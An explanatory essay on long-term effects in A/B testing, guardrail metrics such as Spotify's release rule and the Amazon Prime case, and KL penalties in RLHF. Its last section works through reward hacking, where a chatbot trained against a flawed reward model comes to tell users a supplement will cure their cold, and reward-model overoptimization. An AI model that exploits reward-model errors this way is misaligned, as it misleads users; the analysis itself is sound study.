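YouTube's two-week limit on thumbnail tests is ordinary for the industry. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the experience of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that a typical test lasts between three days and three months. Someone who feels cheated by a thumbnail may start visiting the site less a month later, after the test has ended and the winner has been chosen. Google, Bing and Facebook have each run tests long enough to observe delayed reactions. These tests mostly track *retention* (whether and how often people come back), and some also include satisfaction surveys.

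### A fault that raised Bing's revenue

A bug in a Bing experiment once gave users very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Users searched again because their first search had failed, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant by comparison. The test involved no deception, but the metrics counted a search made in frustration the same as a useful one, much as a click count includes clicks from misled readers.

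This was awkward for Bing, because its executives' two main long-term goals were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. To find a safer measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users is no help in an A/B test, because the experimenter decides how many users each group has. Queries per session is ambiguous, because it may rise when people are struggling and fall when they give up. The team therefore made sessions per user a key part of how Bing judges its tests, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

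Suppose someone visits ten times a month and makes two queries each time, or 20 in all. If worse results lead them to make 2.4 queries per visit, the total rises to 24. If they later cut back to eight visits, it falls to about 19. A short test would record the increase but could easily miss the decline.

In a later experiment, Bing deliberately made its search results worse. Sigerson and colleagues quote a passage saying that users worked harder to refine their searches but "gradually lost confidence so they came back less frequently". Bing still counted revenue. *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on online experiments, describes a combined score that weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of users' experience.

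The effects of a bad experience can also outlast the test. Three months after another fault at Bing, the affected users had still not fully returned to their earlier behavior. Bing saw this as a nuisance because it reused the same groups of users in later tests, and their old reactions distorted the results. Google found a use for such leftover differences.

### How Google measured ad blindness

People who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, an effect Google calls *ads blindness*. Good ads have the opposite effect, *sightedness*. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain why running an ordinary A/B test for longer does not measure this learning well. Showing more ads changes the number of clicks immediately, before anyone has learned anything. That immediate effect changes with the season and with other updates to the search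 engine, and these changes can be larger than the effect of learning.

Google's solution was to treat two groups differently for about three months and then identically again. The table uses invented numbers to show how this works for a change that puts more ads on the page.

| Stage | Control group sees | Treated group sees | Ad clicks, control | Ad clicks, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Usual ads | Usual ads | 100 | 100 |
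| First day of the change | Usual ads | More ads | 100 | 103 |
| After three months | Usual ads | More ads | 100 | 98 |
| After the change ends | Usual ads | Usual ads | 100 | 95 |

The first stage checks that the groups behave alike. In the last stage, both groups see the same ads, so the 5% difference must come from what the treated group learned over the three months. If the test had stopped after a few days, its results would have supported showing the extra ads.

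This method gives an answer only at the end. To follow the learning as it happens, Google adds a third group. Each day it picks a fresh set of browsers that normally see the usual ads and shows them the extra ads for that day only. These browsers and the long-treated group now see the same ads, so a difference between them reflects the months of exposure. After three months in the example, the one-day group would click 103 times and the long-treated group 98, again a difference of about 5%. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) proposes an alternative that has been used in many tests at Microsoft. It doesn't need Google's special test design, but seasonal changes distort it more easily.

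Google recognizes browsers by cookies, which some people delete, so those who remain in a long test might be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because ad quality reliably predicted how people's behavior changed, and it's hard to see why it would predict the quirks of people who keep their cookies. For ten changes to the ads system, people's willingness to click shifted quickly at first and then more slowly, approaching a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

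The team's summary doesn't give a percentage for the drop in clicks, so the best guide to the size of the effect is Google's response. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and says this was good for both users and the business. Short-term tests might well have supported showing more ads.

The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), found that blindness depends on the quality of the ads people have previously seen or clicked, including the pages those ads led to. A misleading ad will often lead to a disappointing page, so measuring blindness could catch some deception. However, the advertiser keeps the click it won by misleading people, while the resulting blindness reduces clicks for every advertiser on the site, so Google has more reason to act than any one advertiser. In 2011 it changed its ad-ranking auction to account for each ad's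 long-term effect and give more weight to users' satisfaction after clicking.

### Fewer notifications and more clickbait

Facebook tried sending some users only a few notifications, chosen for relevance, such as those it predicted people would rate five out of five in a survey. At first these users visited less. The team suspected that more satisfied people would eventually use Facebook more, so it kept the experiment running for a year. Usage slowly recovered and finally exceeded the comparison group's, according to the Meta data scientists quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), who give no figures for the loss or the gain. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) later reported a significant cut in Instagram's daily notification volume, along with a higher click-through rate.

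Another Facebook experiment bears more directly on misleading content. It used a *holdout group*, a random set of users from whom a company withholds a change, sometimes for years, to measure its effect. Facebook's ranking formula included "quality terms" that counted against posts such as clickbait, and the holdout group's feeds used fewer of these terms. Sigerson and colleagues report that after a month the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. Removing the terms for clickbait and "ad farms" had the biggest effect. After two years, the group was less active than other users.

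YouTube saw a similar reversal when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was above the holdout group's. A rule against launching anything that reduces watch time would have blocked this change if applied at three weeks.

These two experiments are the best evidence here that retention can reveal problems that shorter-term engagement measures reward. But they changed the ranking of a whole class of content for months, a much larger change than one misleading headline.

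### How often early results mislead

Most of the specialists Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought that reversals like these are rare and that published accounts exaggerate them because they make good stories. Netflix reviewed 200 tests and found that its decision after two weeks would have matched its decision after two months 95% of the time. Kohavi and colleagues could not find a Microsoft test in which novelty, or users getting used to a change, had turned a statistically significant result into a significant one in the opposite direction.

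But the specialists listed changes to content quality as one of the three main exceptions, along with getting more money from game players and some pricing tests. So the low overall rate is weak evidence about clickbait. Netflix also stopped its comparison at two months, which might have been too early to detect a reversal like Facebook's. The tests that companies run for longer are not typical, because teams normally end a test early if the results are very good or very bad.

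An experimenter who expects a reversal can also see one that isn't there. Kohavi and colleagues show the first four days of a test in which a negative result seemed to be climbing steadily toward zero and beyond. Both groups had seen the same thing, so the early figures were off by chance and drifted back toward zero as more data arrived. Facebook's team had a hunch that usage would recover and kept the test running until it did. That is a reason to want the missing figures, although a gradual recovery over a year is less likely to be due to chance than a trend over four days.

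### How much retention a test can detect

Suppose that 10% of people click on an honest message and 12% on a misleading one. Everyone who clicks on the misleading message believes it, and one in 20 of those who later discover the truth stops using the site. Normally 80% of users return the following month. By the usual statistical standards, a test needs about 3,800 people in each group to detect the extra clicks. It needs far more people to detect the lost users, and the number depends on how many discover the truth.

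| Share of misled people who find out | Fall in the share of users who return | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6 percentage points | 71,000 |
| One third | 0.2 percentage points | 630,000 |
| One in 30 | 0.02 percentage points | 63 million |
| None | 0 | No number is enough |

Detecting a loss one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many people. Checking more variants also takes more people. If a third of the misled people find out, checking 25 variants would take about 16 million people, and checking 1,000 would take 630 million. An experimenter can use less traffic by checking only the variant that won on clicks, but may then wait months to learn that it fails and have to start again with the next one.

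The table's figures also hold only if the full loss has appeared by the time of measurement. According to Sigerson and colleagues, changes to content ranking on social media take about a month to produce half of their long-term effect on daily users. If the effect builds up along an exponential curve, a two-week test captures only 28% of it and needs about 13 times the number of people given in the table. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of advertising after one year could be more than double those after two months.

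Running an experiment longer doesn't always make the measurement more precise. Kohavi and colleagues found that the percentage margin of error for sessions per user stayed almost constant over 31 days. More users entered the test, which should have narrowed the margin, but differences between users grew faster than the average number of sessions and canceled out the gain. The remedy was to put more users into the test each day.

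The effects of stronger irritants are easier to detect. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* analyzed three natural experiments involving 10 million people on Yahoo's front page and found up to 6% less traffic from people who had seen intrusive ads. The reduction lasted more than sixty days.

Satisfaction is harder to measure at this scale because it requires asking people. Since 2013, Facebook has kept 0.5% of its users in a holdout group that sees no ads. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 53,166 users in 2022, asking how much money they would want in exchange for giving up Facebook for a month. The answers averaged about $31 among users with ads and $32 among those without. The difference was not statistically significant, though the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 10% or more. Yet users with ads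 spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so a change can alter behavior for years without a clear effect on how much people say the service is worth to them.

But a holdout group can reveal harm that is too small to find in any single test. Suppose a company publishes 50 winning messages, and each lowers retention by 0.02 percentage points. Detecting one of these losses would take 63 million people in each group, but if the losses add up to one percentage point, about 26,000 in each group would be enough. The company would still not know which messages were responsible. It might also miss the loss if honest improvements over the same period won back as many users as the falsehoods drove away. Facebook's clickbait experiment avoided this second problem by withholding only the quality terms.

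### Predicting retention from earlier measures

Companies that can't wait to measure retention try to predict it. A *surrogate* is a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term one. The simplest is the same measure taken early, such as the number of active users after a week in place of the number after six months. Sigerson and colleagues report that this is often hard to improve on. A *surrogate index* combines several early measures into a forecast. *Experiments with Predictive Long Term Guardrail Metrics* (2022) describes how Lyft, the ride-hailing company, judged its tests by forecasts of each user's retention and revenue, because waiting six months or more for the real figures would have slowed its work.

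Most forecasts rely on records of how users normally behave, which can be misleading. People with a lot of free time click more today and are more likely to still be users in six months, so a model may wrongly predict that getting people to click makes them stay. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, forecasts from such records were often wrong about the long-term effect of ads, and sometimes got even its direction wrong.

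Learning from past experiments is safer, but it needs at least one long experiment per measure in the index, and few companies have enough. Google's model of ad blindness had very few data points because each required a study of about three months. The model worked for a fairly large class of changes to the ads system, but the team found changes to the page's design much harder to model.

Luck can also make a surrogate look better than it is. If one group in a test has keener users by chance, it will have both more clicks in the first week and more visits later, even if the tested change did nothing. Over many tests, clicks will then appear to predict retention. One remedy is to split each test's users at random into two halves and compare the early clicks of one half with the later visits of the other, so that the same chance difference no longer affects both figures.

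Even a sound surrogate can fail when a company starts selecting for it. One specialist gave Sigerson and colleagues the example of past tests in which activity on day 7 correlated with activity on day 60. If a team then sent everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 would rise for a reason unrelated to whether people want to stay. A false promise that "part two arrives next week" might do the same. As with clicks, the more variants a company compares, the more likely it is to find one like this.

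### Falsehoods that nobody discovers

Retention, like YouTube's satisfaction surveys, depends on what people think has happened to them. A reader who buys a useless supplement and then recovers from a cold may credit the supplement and come back to buy more. Even people who notice a bad outcome may blame someone else. Credit Karma's members knew when a lender had refused them, but they could easily have blamed the lender, and the refusal gave them a good reason to keep checking their credit scores.

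Choosing by retention therefore removes falsehoods that people notice and resent, but not those they never discover. If one variant in five is misleading and users never discover the falsehood in one in ten of those, then 2% of the candidate pool is misleading in a way that choosing by retention won't remove. The chance that a random set contains at least one such variant is 6% for a set of three, 40% for a set of 25, and nearly 100% for a set of 1,000. Such a variant may also beat the accurate ones on retention if people like what they falsely believe, and a longer test would then confirm it as the winner.

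Chatbots may be especially exposed to this, because people often ask them about things they can't easily check. Sigerson and colleagues briefly note that developers may have similar trouble predicting long-term use when they adjust a model or its standing instructions. Quicker measures, such as the thumbs-up ratings OpenAI collects, also come from users who may not know that an answer is wrong. Finding these errors requires checking answers against something other than the user's reaction, such as the lenders' decisions in Credit Karma's case.

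## Spotify's shipping rule: guardrail metrics that can veto a winner

A check on accuracy protects people only if a bad result can stop a release. Under Spotify's written rule for its A/B tests, a bad result on some metrics can do so. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain how the rule combines all the results of a test into one recommendation, to release a change or hold it back. Spotify didn't design the rule to prevent deception, and the examples are metrics such as listening time and crashes. But a company could add the share of applicants that lenders refuse, or any other measurable sign of deception, and the same statistics would apply.

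### The four conditions for release

The rule sorts metrics into four kinds. In the table, δ is a change's true effect on a metric, signed so that higher is better, and m is the non-inferiority margin.

| Kind of metric | Example | The test starts by assuming | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Minutes of music played | No improvement (δ ≤ 0) | At least one success metric shows δ > 0 |
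| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | Unacceptable harm (δ ≤ −m) | Every guardrail shows δ > −m |
| Deterioration | Share of users who have a crash | No harm (δ ≥ 0) | No metric shows δ < 0 |
| Quality | Sizes of the two groups | The experiment ran properly | No check finds a fault |

A guardrail metric uses a *non-inferiority test*, which blocks the change unless there is good evidence that any loss is smaller than the margin. A deterioration metric also looks for harm, but it blocks the change only if there is good evidence of a loss.

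Suppose the margin for podcast listening is 1%, and a small test measures a fall of 0.5%, give or take 0.7 points. The true fall could be as large as 1.2%, so the guardrail blocks the change. The deterioration test doesn't block it, because listening might have risen by 0.2%. With four times as many users, the uncertainty halves to 0.35 points. If the measured fall is still 0.5%, the true fall is probably between 0.15% and 0.85%. The change now passes the guardrail but fails the deterioration test.

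Spotify also runs the deterioration test on every success and guardrail metric. Schultzberg and colleagues recommend this partly because experimenters find margins hard to choose and may set them too wide.

The quality checks detect faults in the experiment itself, such as groups of unexpected sizes. Such a check would probably have caught the suspected cache fault at Upworthy.

Under Spotify's rule, a failed guardrail vetoes a change no matter how much the change increases music listening. This is stricter than a combined score like Bing's, in which enough extra revenue can make up for fewer visits.

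### What each extra guardrail costs

Each test usually has to be stricter when there are many, because every test is another chance for luck to produce a false result. If a useless change has a 5% chance of appearing to improve each of five unrelated success metrics, it will appear to improve at least one of them 23% of the time. Spotify therefore divides the 5% among the five metrics, testing each at 1%.

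Guardrails don't need this adjustment, because a change has to pass all of them. Suppose a change really cuts podcast listening by more than the margin. Spotify can release it by mistake only if the podcast test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding a guardrail on crashes can't raise that figure, because the change then has to pass both tests.

Requiring a change to pass every guardrail blocks some harmless changes. Experimenters commonly plan a test to have 80% *power*, which for a guardrail means that a change with no effect on the metric passes 80% of the time. If there are five guardrails and their results are independent, a harmless change passes all five only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. With ten guardrails, it passes them all 11% of the time. Fewer harmless changes are blocked when the guardrails rise and fall together, because a change that passes one will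 then usually pass the others.

To correct for this, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the acceptable failure rate (here 20%) by the number of guardrails plus one, with the extra one for the success metrics. With five guardrails, each test then needs about 97% power, which takes roughly twice as many users. In their simulations with five independent success metrics and five independent guardrails, the full rule approved 86% of real improvements with corrections for both kinds of metric, but only 26% without any correction.

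Blocking a harmless change doesn't deceive anyone, but it gives teams a reason to use fewer guardrails. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters hesitate to include some metrics because the tests would need too many users. The metrics most likely to reveal deception can be among those that need the most users, as the retention figures showed.

### How often companies use the veto

Spotify applies some guardrails, such as app stability, to every experiment and others to particular parts of the app, so a team can't leave out an inconvenient one. Spotify rolls back 42% of the changes it tests after guardrail metrics detect a problem, according to *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* (Rydberg, 2026).

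That figure overstates how often the guardrails veto a change. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* explains that the 42% also includes changes that failed to improve their success metric. Both pages promote Confidence, Spotify's experimentation software, and neither gives a separate figure for guardrails.

The veto isn't automatic, either. When a success metric improves and a guardrail gets worse, Rydberg calls the decision "a judgment call" and tells teams to investigate how large the loss is, whether it lasts, and whether the guardrail matters to users. Some of this is sensible, because a guardrail can fail by chance or measure something unimportant. But Rydberg also advises teams to choose guardrails before the experiment, since a team that waits for the results will "find a way to explain away every one". A team deciding whether to respect a failed guardrail faces the same temptation,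 because it has just seen its change win.

InfoQ (2021) reports that Airbnb's guardrails flagged about 25 experiments a month for review, and that the company eventually stopped about five of them. The other 20 or so went ahead, but the published figures don't show how many of those were false alarms and how many were real losses that reviewers accepted.

Airbnb also sets its thresholds partly for convenience. A small loss takes longer to measure in an experiment that reaches fewer users. The company can allow a larger apparent loss in these experiments before anyone has to review them, so that all experiments can finish in a similar time.

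### Small losses that add up

A change can pass a guardrail and still do some harm, and the harm accumulates over many releases. If a company tolerates a 1% loss on each release and makes ten changes that each pass with a 0.9% loss, the metric falls by about 8.6%, to 0.991¹⁰ of its original value.

Spotify's full rule would stop most changes that harmful. A true loss of 0.9% is too close to the margin to pass the guardrail reliably in a small test, and the deterioration test detects it in a large one. By a rough calculation, such a change gets through no more than about one time in eight, whatever the size of the test. A company that ran very large tests with only the guardrail would release nearly all such changes.

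Smaller losses pass more easily. In a test just large enough for 80% power, a change that loses 0.2% passes the 1% guardrail about 64% of the time, not much less often than a harmless change, which passes 80% of the time. Fifty releases that each lose 0.2% would lower the metric by about 9.5%. Rydberg gives a 0.2% loss as an example of a regression that compounds when nobody is watching, but losses this small can compound even when a guardrail monitors the metric.

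A company could limit total losses by capping each team's annual losses, or track the total with a holdout group. Either would help with slightly misleading messages that accumulate over time, provided the metric reflects the harm they do.

### Repeated chances to pass

Spotify's 5% limit applies to each change separately. In 2025, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the app's mobile home screen. If 200 of those changes had done unacceptable harm, the guardrails could have passed up to about ten of them. Rydberg expects the number of candidates to grow because AI tools have made features cheaper to build, and a team that builds four times as many features of the same average quality will also build four times as many bad ones.

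The problem is worse when variants compete for one place. Suppose a veto misses one misleading variant in ten, at random, and a test includes ten misleading variants. The chance that at least one gets past the veto is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 25, it's 93%. The variant that gets through may well be the one readers see, because the falsehood that raised its click rate still gives it an advantage over honest variants.

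A veto gives less protection if the experimenter responds to it by checking the next variant. If the ten misleading variants have the ten highest click rates, an experimenter who works down the list until something passes will publish one of them 65% of the time. The rate falls to 10% if the experimenter checks only the top scorer and keeps the existing message when it fails. The veto is equally accurate in both cases, but working down the list creates up to ten chances to miss a misleading variant.

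### Choosing among variants that appear safe

The variant with the highest measured click rate tends to be one whose clicks were overestimated. This winner's curse also affects guardrails. When many variants are harmful, most of those that appear safe do so because the test underestimated their harm by chance.

In an invented example, every variant lowers a guardrail metric by 2%, twice the allowed 1% margin, and measurements are typically off by half a percentage point. An experimenter who ignores this uncertainty accepts any variant whose measured loss is under 1%. A single variant has about a 2% chance of passing, but there is a 44% chance that at least one of 25 will pass. Among 1,000, about 23 pass. Those that pass have an average measured loss of about 0.8%, so they look acceptable even though they do as much harm as the rest.

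The experimenter can test the chosen variant again on new users, because the luck in the first measurement doesn't carry over. Or they can use *simultaneous bounds*, which are estimates of each variant's effect that are pessimistic enough that, 95% of the time, no variant is worse than its bound. The experimenter can then choose any variant whose bound is within the margin, however many variants there were to choose from.

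The table assumes the measurements are independent. The second column also assumes the worst case, in which every variant's loss exactly equals the margin and each has the usual 5% chance of passing. The last column shows how many people each variant needs for a harmless one to keep an 80% chance of passing.

| Variants | Chance that at least one bad variant passes separate tests | People per variant with simultaneous bounds |
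|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 × the usual number |
| 3 | 14% | 1.4 × |
| 25 | 72% | 2.2 × |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 3.6 × |

Simultaneous bounds keep the chance at or below 5% in every row. The number of people needed per variant grows slowly, but testing 1,000 variants still takes 3,600 times as many people as testing one. A company with enough traffic can therefore solve the problem of bad luck in measuring the guardrail, even under strong selection.

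### A ride-hailing simulation

Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, measured how much these bounds help in a simulation of taxi service that involved no deception. In the simulation, a ride-hailing company offers drivers a bonus to work in certain New York City zones. The bonus increases trips there but draws drivers away from neighboring zones. The company wants as many extra trips as possible, with a guardrail that limits the trips lost in the 46 zones where riders already wait longest.

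The researchers took normal demand and waiting times from 3.1 million real trips and invented the effects of the bonus, so they knew which plans were safe. In each run, the company chose among 8 to 16 plans, using a simulated log of earlier experiments. It could also *abstain*, which meant keeping the existing arrangement. The table gives results for six months of data, in a scenario where only the long-wait zones lose drivers.

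| How the company judged safety | Unsafe choices | Abstained | Average gain in trips per half hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss within the margin | 16% (755 of 4,722) | 1.6% | 307.2 |
| Simultaneous bounds | 0.7% (26 of 3,697) | 23% | 214.4 |
| Simultaneous bounds with bias correction | 0.06% (2 of 3,571) | 26% | 175.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the bounds themselves. The bias correction deals with a different kind of error. The company has rarely tried the exact combination of bonuses in a plan, so it has to estimate the effect from similar combinations, and the estimate can be wrong in the same direction however much data it has. The correction calculates how large this error could be and subtracts it from the bound:

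lower bound = estimated effect − largest possible bias − allowance for chance

A plan passes if its lower bound is no worse than the agreed loss. The average gain was 43% smaller under this rule than with estimates alone, though some of the larger gain came from plans that broke the guardrail.

In another scenario, where every zone could lose drivers, unsafe plans also tended to reduce total trips, so choosing by trips already avoided most of them. Using estimates alone led to unsafe choices less than 1% of the time. A guardrail is needed most when harm and the proxy rise together, as they do when a false claim attracts clicks.

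Kim and colleagues also changed how the company drew up its plans. With the original method, 34% of the plans were unsafe. A more detailed model of each zone reduced that to between 1% and 2%. When the company then chose by estimates alone, its choice was unsafe at most 2.1% of the time, even in the scenario from the table. With the full set of precautions, it made no unsafe choices and abstained in only 0.3% of runs. Improving the candidate pool therefore made the choice safer and left fewer unsafe plans for the veto to reject.

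The safeguards failed when the company's model left out the way harm spread. In one set of runs, the bonuses also drew drivers from distant zones linked by common trips, but the company looked only at neighboring zones. Even with simultaneous bounds and the bias correction, 56% of its choices were unsafe. In some other runs with unmeasured effects, unsafe choices became more common as data accumulated, because the allowance for chance shrank while the error stayed the same.

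The same problem can occur with misleading messages. If a guardrail counts complaints and readers never discover the falsehood, testing the message on more users will only make the company more confident that it is harmless.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" trial

A guardrail can also block an improvement if it protects the wrong thing. In November 2020, Facebook engineers and data scientists told colleagues about a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported the results in the *New York Times* article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*.

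The team had asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. The team trained a model to predict these ratings and used it to move posts likely to be rated bad lower in people's feeds. This made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, the results were good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach".

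Facebook approved the second version, which demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More objectionable material stayed in people's feeds, and neither sessions nor time spent fell.

Sessions worked here as a guardrail, though the metric wasn't called one. Bing had chosen almost the same measure, sessions per user, because it fell when search results were poor. But at Facebook it fell when the feed contained less of what users called bad for the world. A search engine's users usually want to finish a task, so their return is fairly good evidence that it served them well. People may return to a social network because a post made them angry or to see how an argument turned out.

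The fall might also have been temporary, like the one in Facebook's holdout experiment with clickbait. Roose and colleagues don't report how long the 2020 trial ran or how far sessions fell, so we can't tell whether the first version would have done better in a longer test.

Facebook disputed the broader suggestion that growth decided such matters. Joe Osborne, a spokesman, said the company never made a change to the News Feed solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the people who had spoken to the *Times* had no decision-making authority. The trial was also only an indirect test of deception, because users rated posts by their effect on the world, and someone who believes a false post may well rate it as good.

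### Clearer sign-up pages at Amazon

The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that Amazon's checkout pages led millions of shoppers to join Prime, the company's paid membership, without realizing it. One page showed a large button labeled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", which enrolled them, and a much less noticeable link for declining.

The FTC says that Amazon regularly tested new designs for these pages and judged its Prime department by the number of Prime subscribers. According to the complaint, executives slowed, avoided or reversed changes that would have made sign-up clearer, because those changes reduced subscriptions. One internal memo allegedly said that clarifying the process was not the "right approach" because it would cause a "shock" to business performance. At a meeting in June 2019, a senior vice president allegedly told staff not to fix accidental sign-ups unless they could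 do so without reducing the number of subscribers.

If the allegation is true, that instruction amounted to a guardrail on subscriptions with a margin close to zero, which would have been very hard for an honest design to pass. In an invented example, the existing page produces 100 sign-ups, 15 of them accidental, and a clearer page produces 90, all intentional. The clearer page produces more intentional sign-ups, 90 against 85, but the guardrail blocks it because total subscriptions fall by 10%.

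A non-inferiority test compares a change with what is already in place. If the existing page misleads people, the sign-ups it gained by misleading them become part of the standard an honest page has to meet. Tighter margins and larger tests make this worse, because they detect the honest page's drop in sign-ups more reliably.

Amazon could instead have used accidental sign-ups as the guardrail, and allegedly had some of the data. Between November 2018 and February 2019 it surveyed people who canceled Prime, and one of the reasons they could give was "I did not mean to sign up for Amazon Prime". The survey would have missed anyone who hadn't yet noticed the charge, and Amazon allegedly recognized in an internal memo that this could go on for several billing periods. In September 2020 it also estimated how many subscribers didn't know they were members. The public copy of the complaint redacts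 both results.

The complaint describes a similar conflict over cancellation. Amazon called its cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Cancelling from Amazon's home page took at least six clicks on a computer and eight on a phone. The complaint alleges that Amazon measured the success of the process by how many cancellations it prevented, and that executives slowed or rejected simpler versions that hurt the business. By that measure, someone who gave up in confusion counted the same as someone who decided Prime was worth keeping. Amazon simplified the process for at least some subscribers shortly before the FTC sued in 2023.

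A jury trial began on September 22, 2025, and the two sides settled on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). The court had already rejected several of Amazon's defenses, including an argument that the law was too vague. Amazon neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Amazon Settles FTC Lawsuit Highlighting Regulatory Scrutiny of Subscription Practices* (2025). It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrollment or obstacles to canceling had affected 35 million people.

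The settlement also requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime, state the price and renewal terms during sign-up, and let people cancel as easily as they joined. Like the fixed ceiling on refusals suggested for Credit Karma, these requirements don't depend on a comparison with the previous page. Amazon has to provide the button even if a test shows that it reduces subscriptions.

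## KL penalties in language-model training

A guardrail metric protects only against harms that someone has thought to measure. Developers of language models often use a KL penalty, which penalizes the model during training for any move away from its earlier behavior, whether or not anyone has identified the change as harmful. The penalty limits how strongly training can select for a high score. It can discourage misleading answers that nobody foresaw, but it discourages unusual good answers just as much.

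### The penalized objective

The score usually comes from people's judgments, in a method called *RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Raters pick the answer they prefer from each pair, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is usually calculated as 1/(1 + e^(−lead)), where the lead is A's score minus B's, so a two-point lead means an 88% chance. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

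Because the reward model makes mistakes, developers don't simply maximize the score. They maximize

average score − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is normally the language model before this stage of training. β is the number of points subtracted from the score for each nat of divergence. A high β keeps the trained model close to the reference model, and a β of zero removes the penalty.

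*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible trade-off with calculus. At the optimum, an answer's score minus β × ln(trained probability / reference probability) must be the same for every answer. Otherwise, moving a little probability from one answer to another would still pay. Solving for the trained probability gives

trained probability = reference probability × exp(score / β) ÷ Z

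where Z is the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a way of updating beliefs. The reference model supplies the starting beliefs, the scores are the evidence, and β determines how much the evidence counts. A real language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to calculate Z, so training algorithms only approximate this result.

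### An example with three answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a supplement will cure their cold. The reference model gives one of three answers: that there is no good evidence for it (60% of the time), that they should ask a pharmacist (39.9%), or that it will cure them within a day (0.1%). The reward model scores these at 1, 0.5 and 3. Their true values to the user are 1, 0.5 and −1, so the reward model is right about the first two and badly wrong about the third. The formula gives these results:

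| β | Accurate | Ask a pharmacist | Misleading | KL (nats) | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 70.6% | 28.5% | 0.9% | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 74.9% | 18.3% | 6.8% | 0.31 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 16.5% | 1.5% | 82.0% | 5.24 | 2.63 | −0.65 |

At first, training helps, mostly by replacing the unhelpful answer with the accurate one. As β falls further, the misleading answer becomes the most likely, even though the average score keeps rising.

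A model that always gave the misleading answer would have a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the reference model. With β at 0.25, the penalty is 1.7 points, which is less than the misleading answer's two-point lead over the accurate one. Raising β to 1 increases the penalty to 6.9 points, well above that lead.

The penalty depends on how rare an answer is, and false answers can be common. If the reference model had given the misleading answer 10% of the time and the pharmacist answer 30%, the misleading answer's share would have risen to 49% with a β of 1, compared with 0.9% in the table. A phrase as ordinary as "pre-approved" would incur very little penalty.

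### Early stopping

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The experiments, done at OpenAI, used models of the GPT-3 generation, which are tiny by today's standards, but later studies have often copied their design. Collecting human judgments at every stage of training was too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold-standard" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used most of them to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and graded the results with the gold-standard model.

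They measured selection by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and fitted a curve for each method:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The gain is the improvement in the gold-standard score. The constants a and b differ between the methods. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors undo that improvement.

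The best-of-n curve is a parabola that falls back to zero at twice the distance d of its peak. Because d is the square root of the divergence, this happens at four times the peak's divergence. If quality peaks at 2 nats, the gain is gone by 8 nats, and beyond that the answers are worse than they were before any selection. The curve for reinforcement learning returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak, but it is less reliable at very small distances, where it rises implausibly fast.

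Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000. Bigger proxies and more training data gave better results, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Making the language model five times as large barely changed the KL divergence at which quality peaked.

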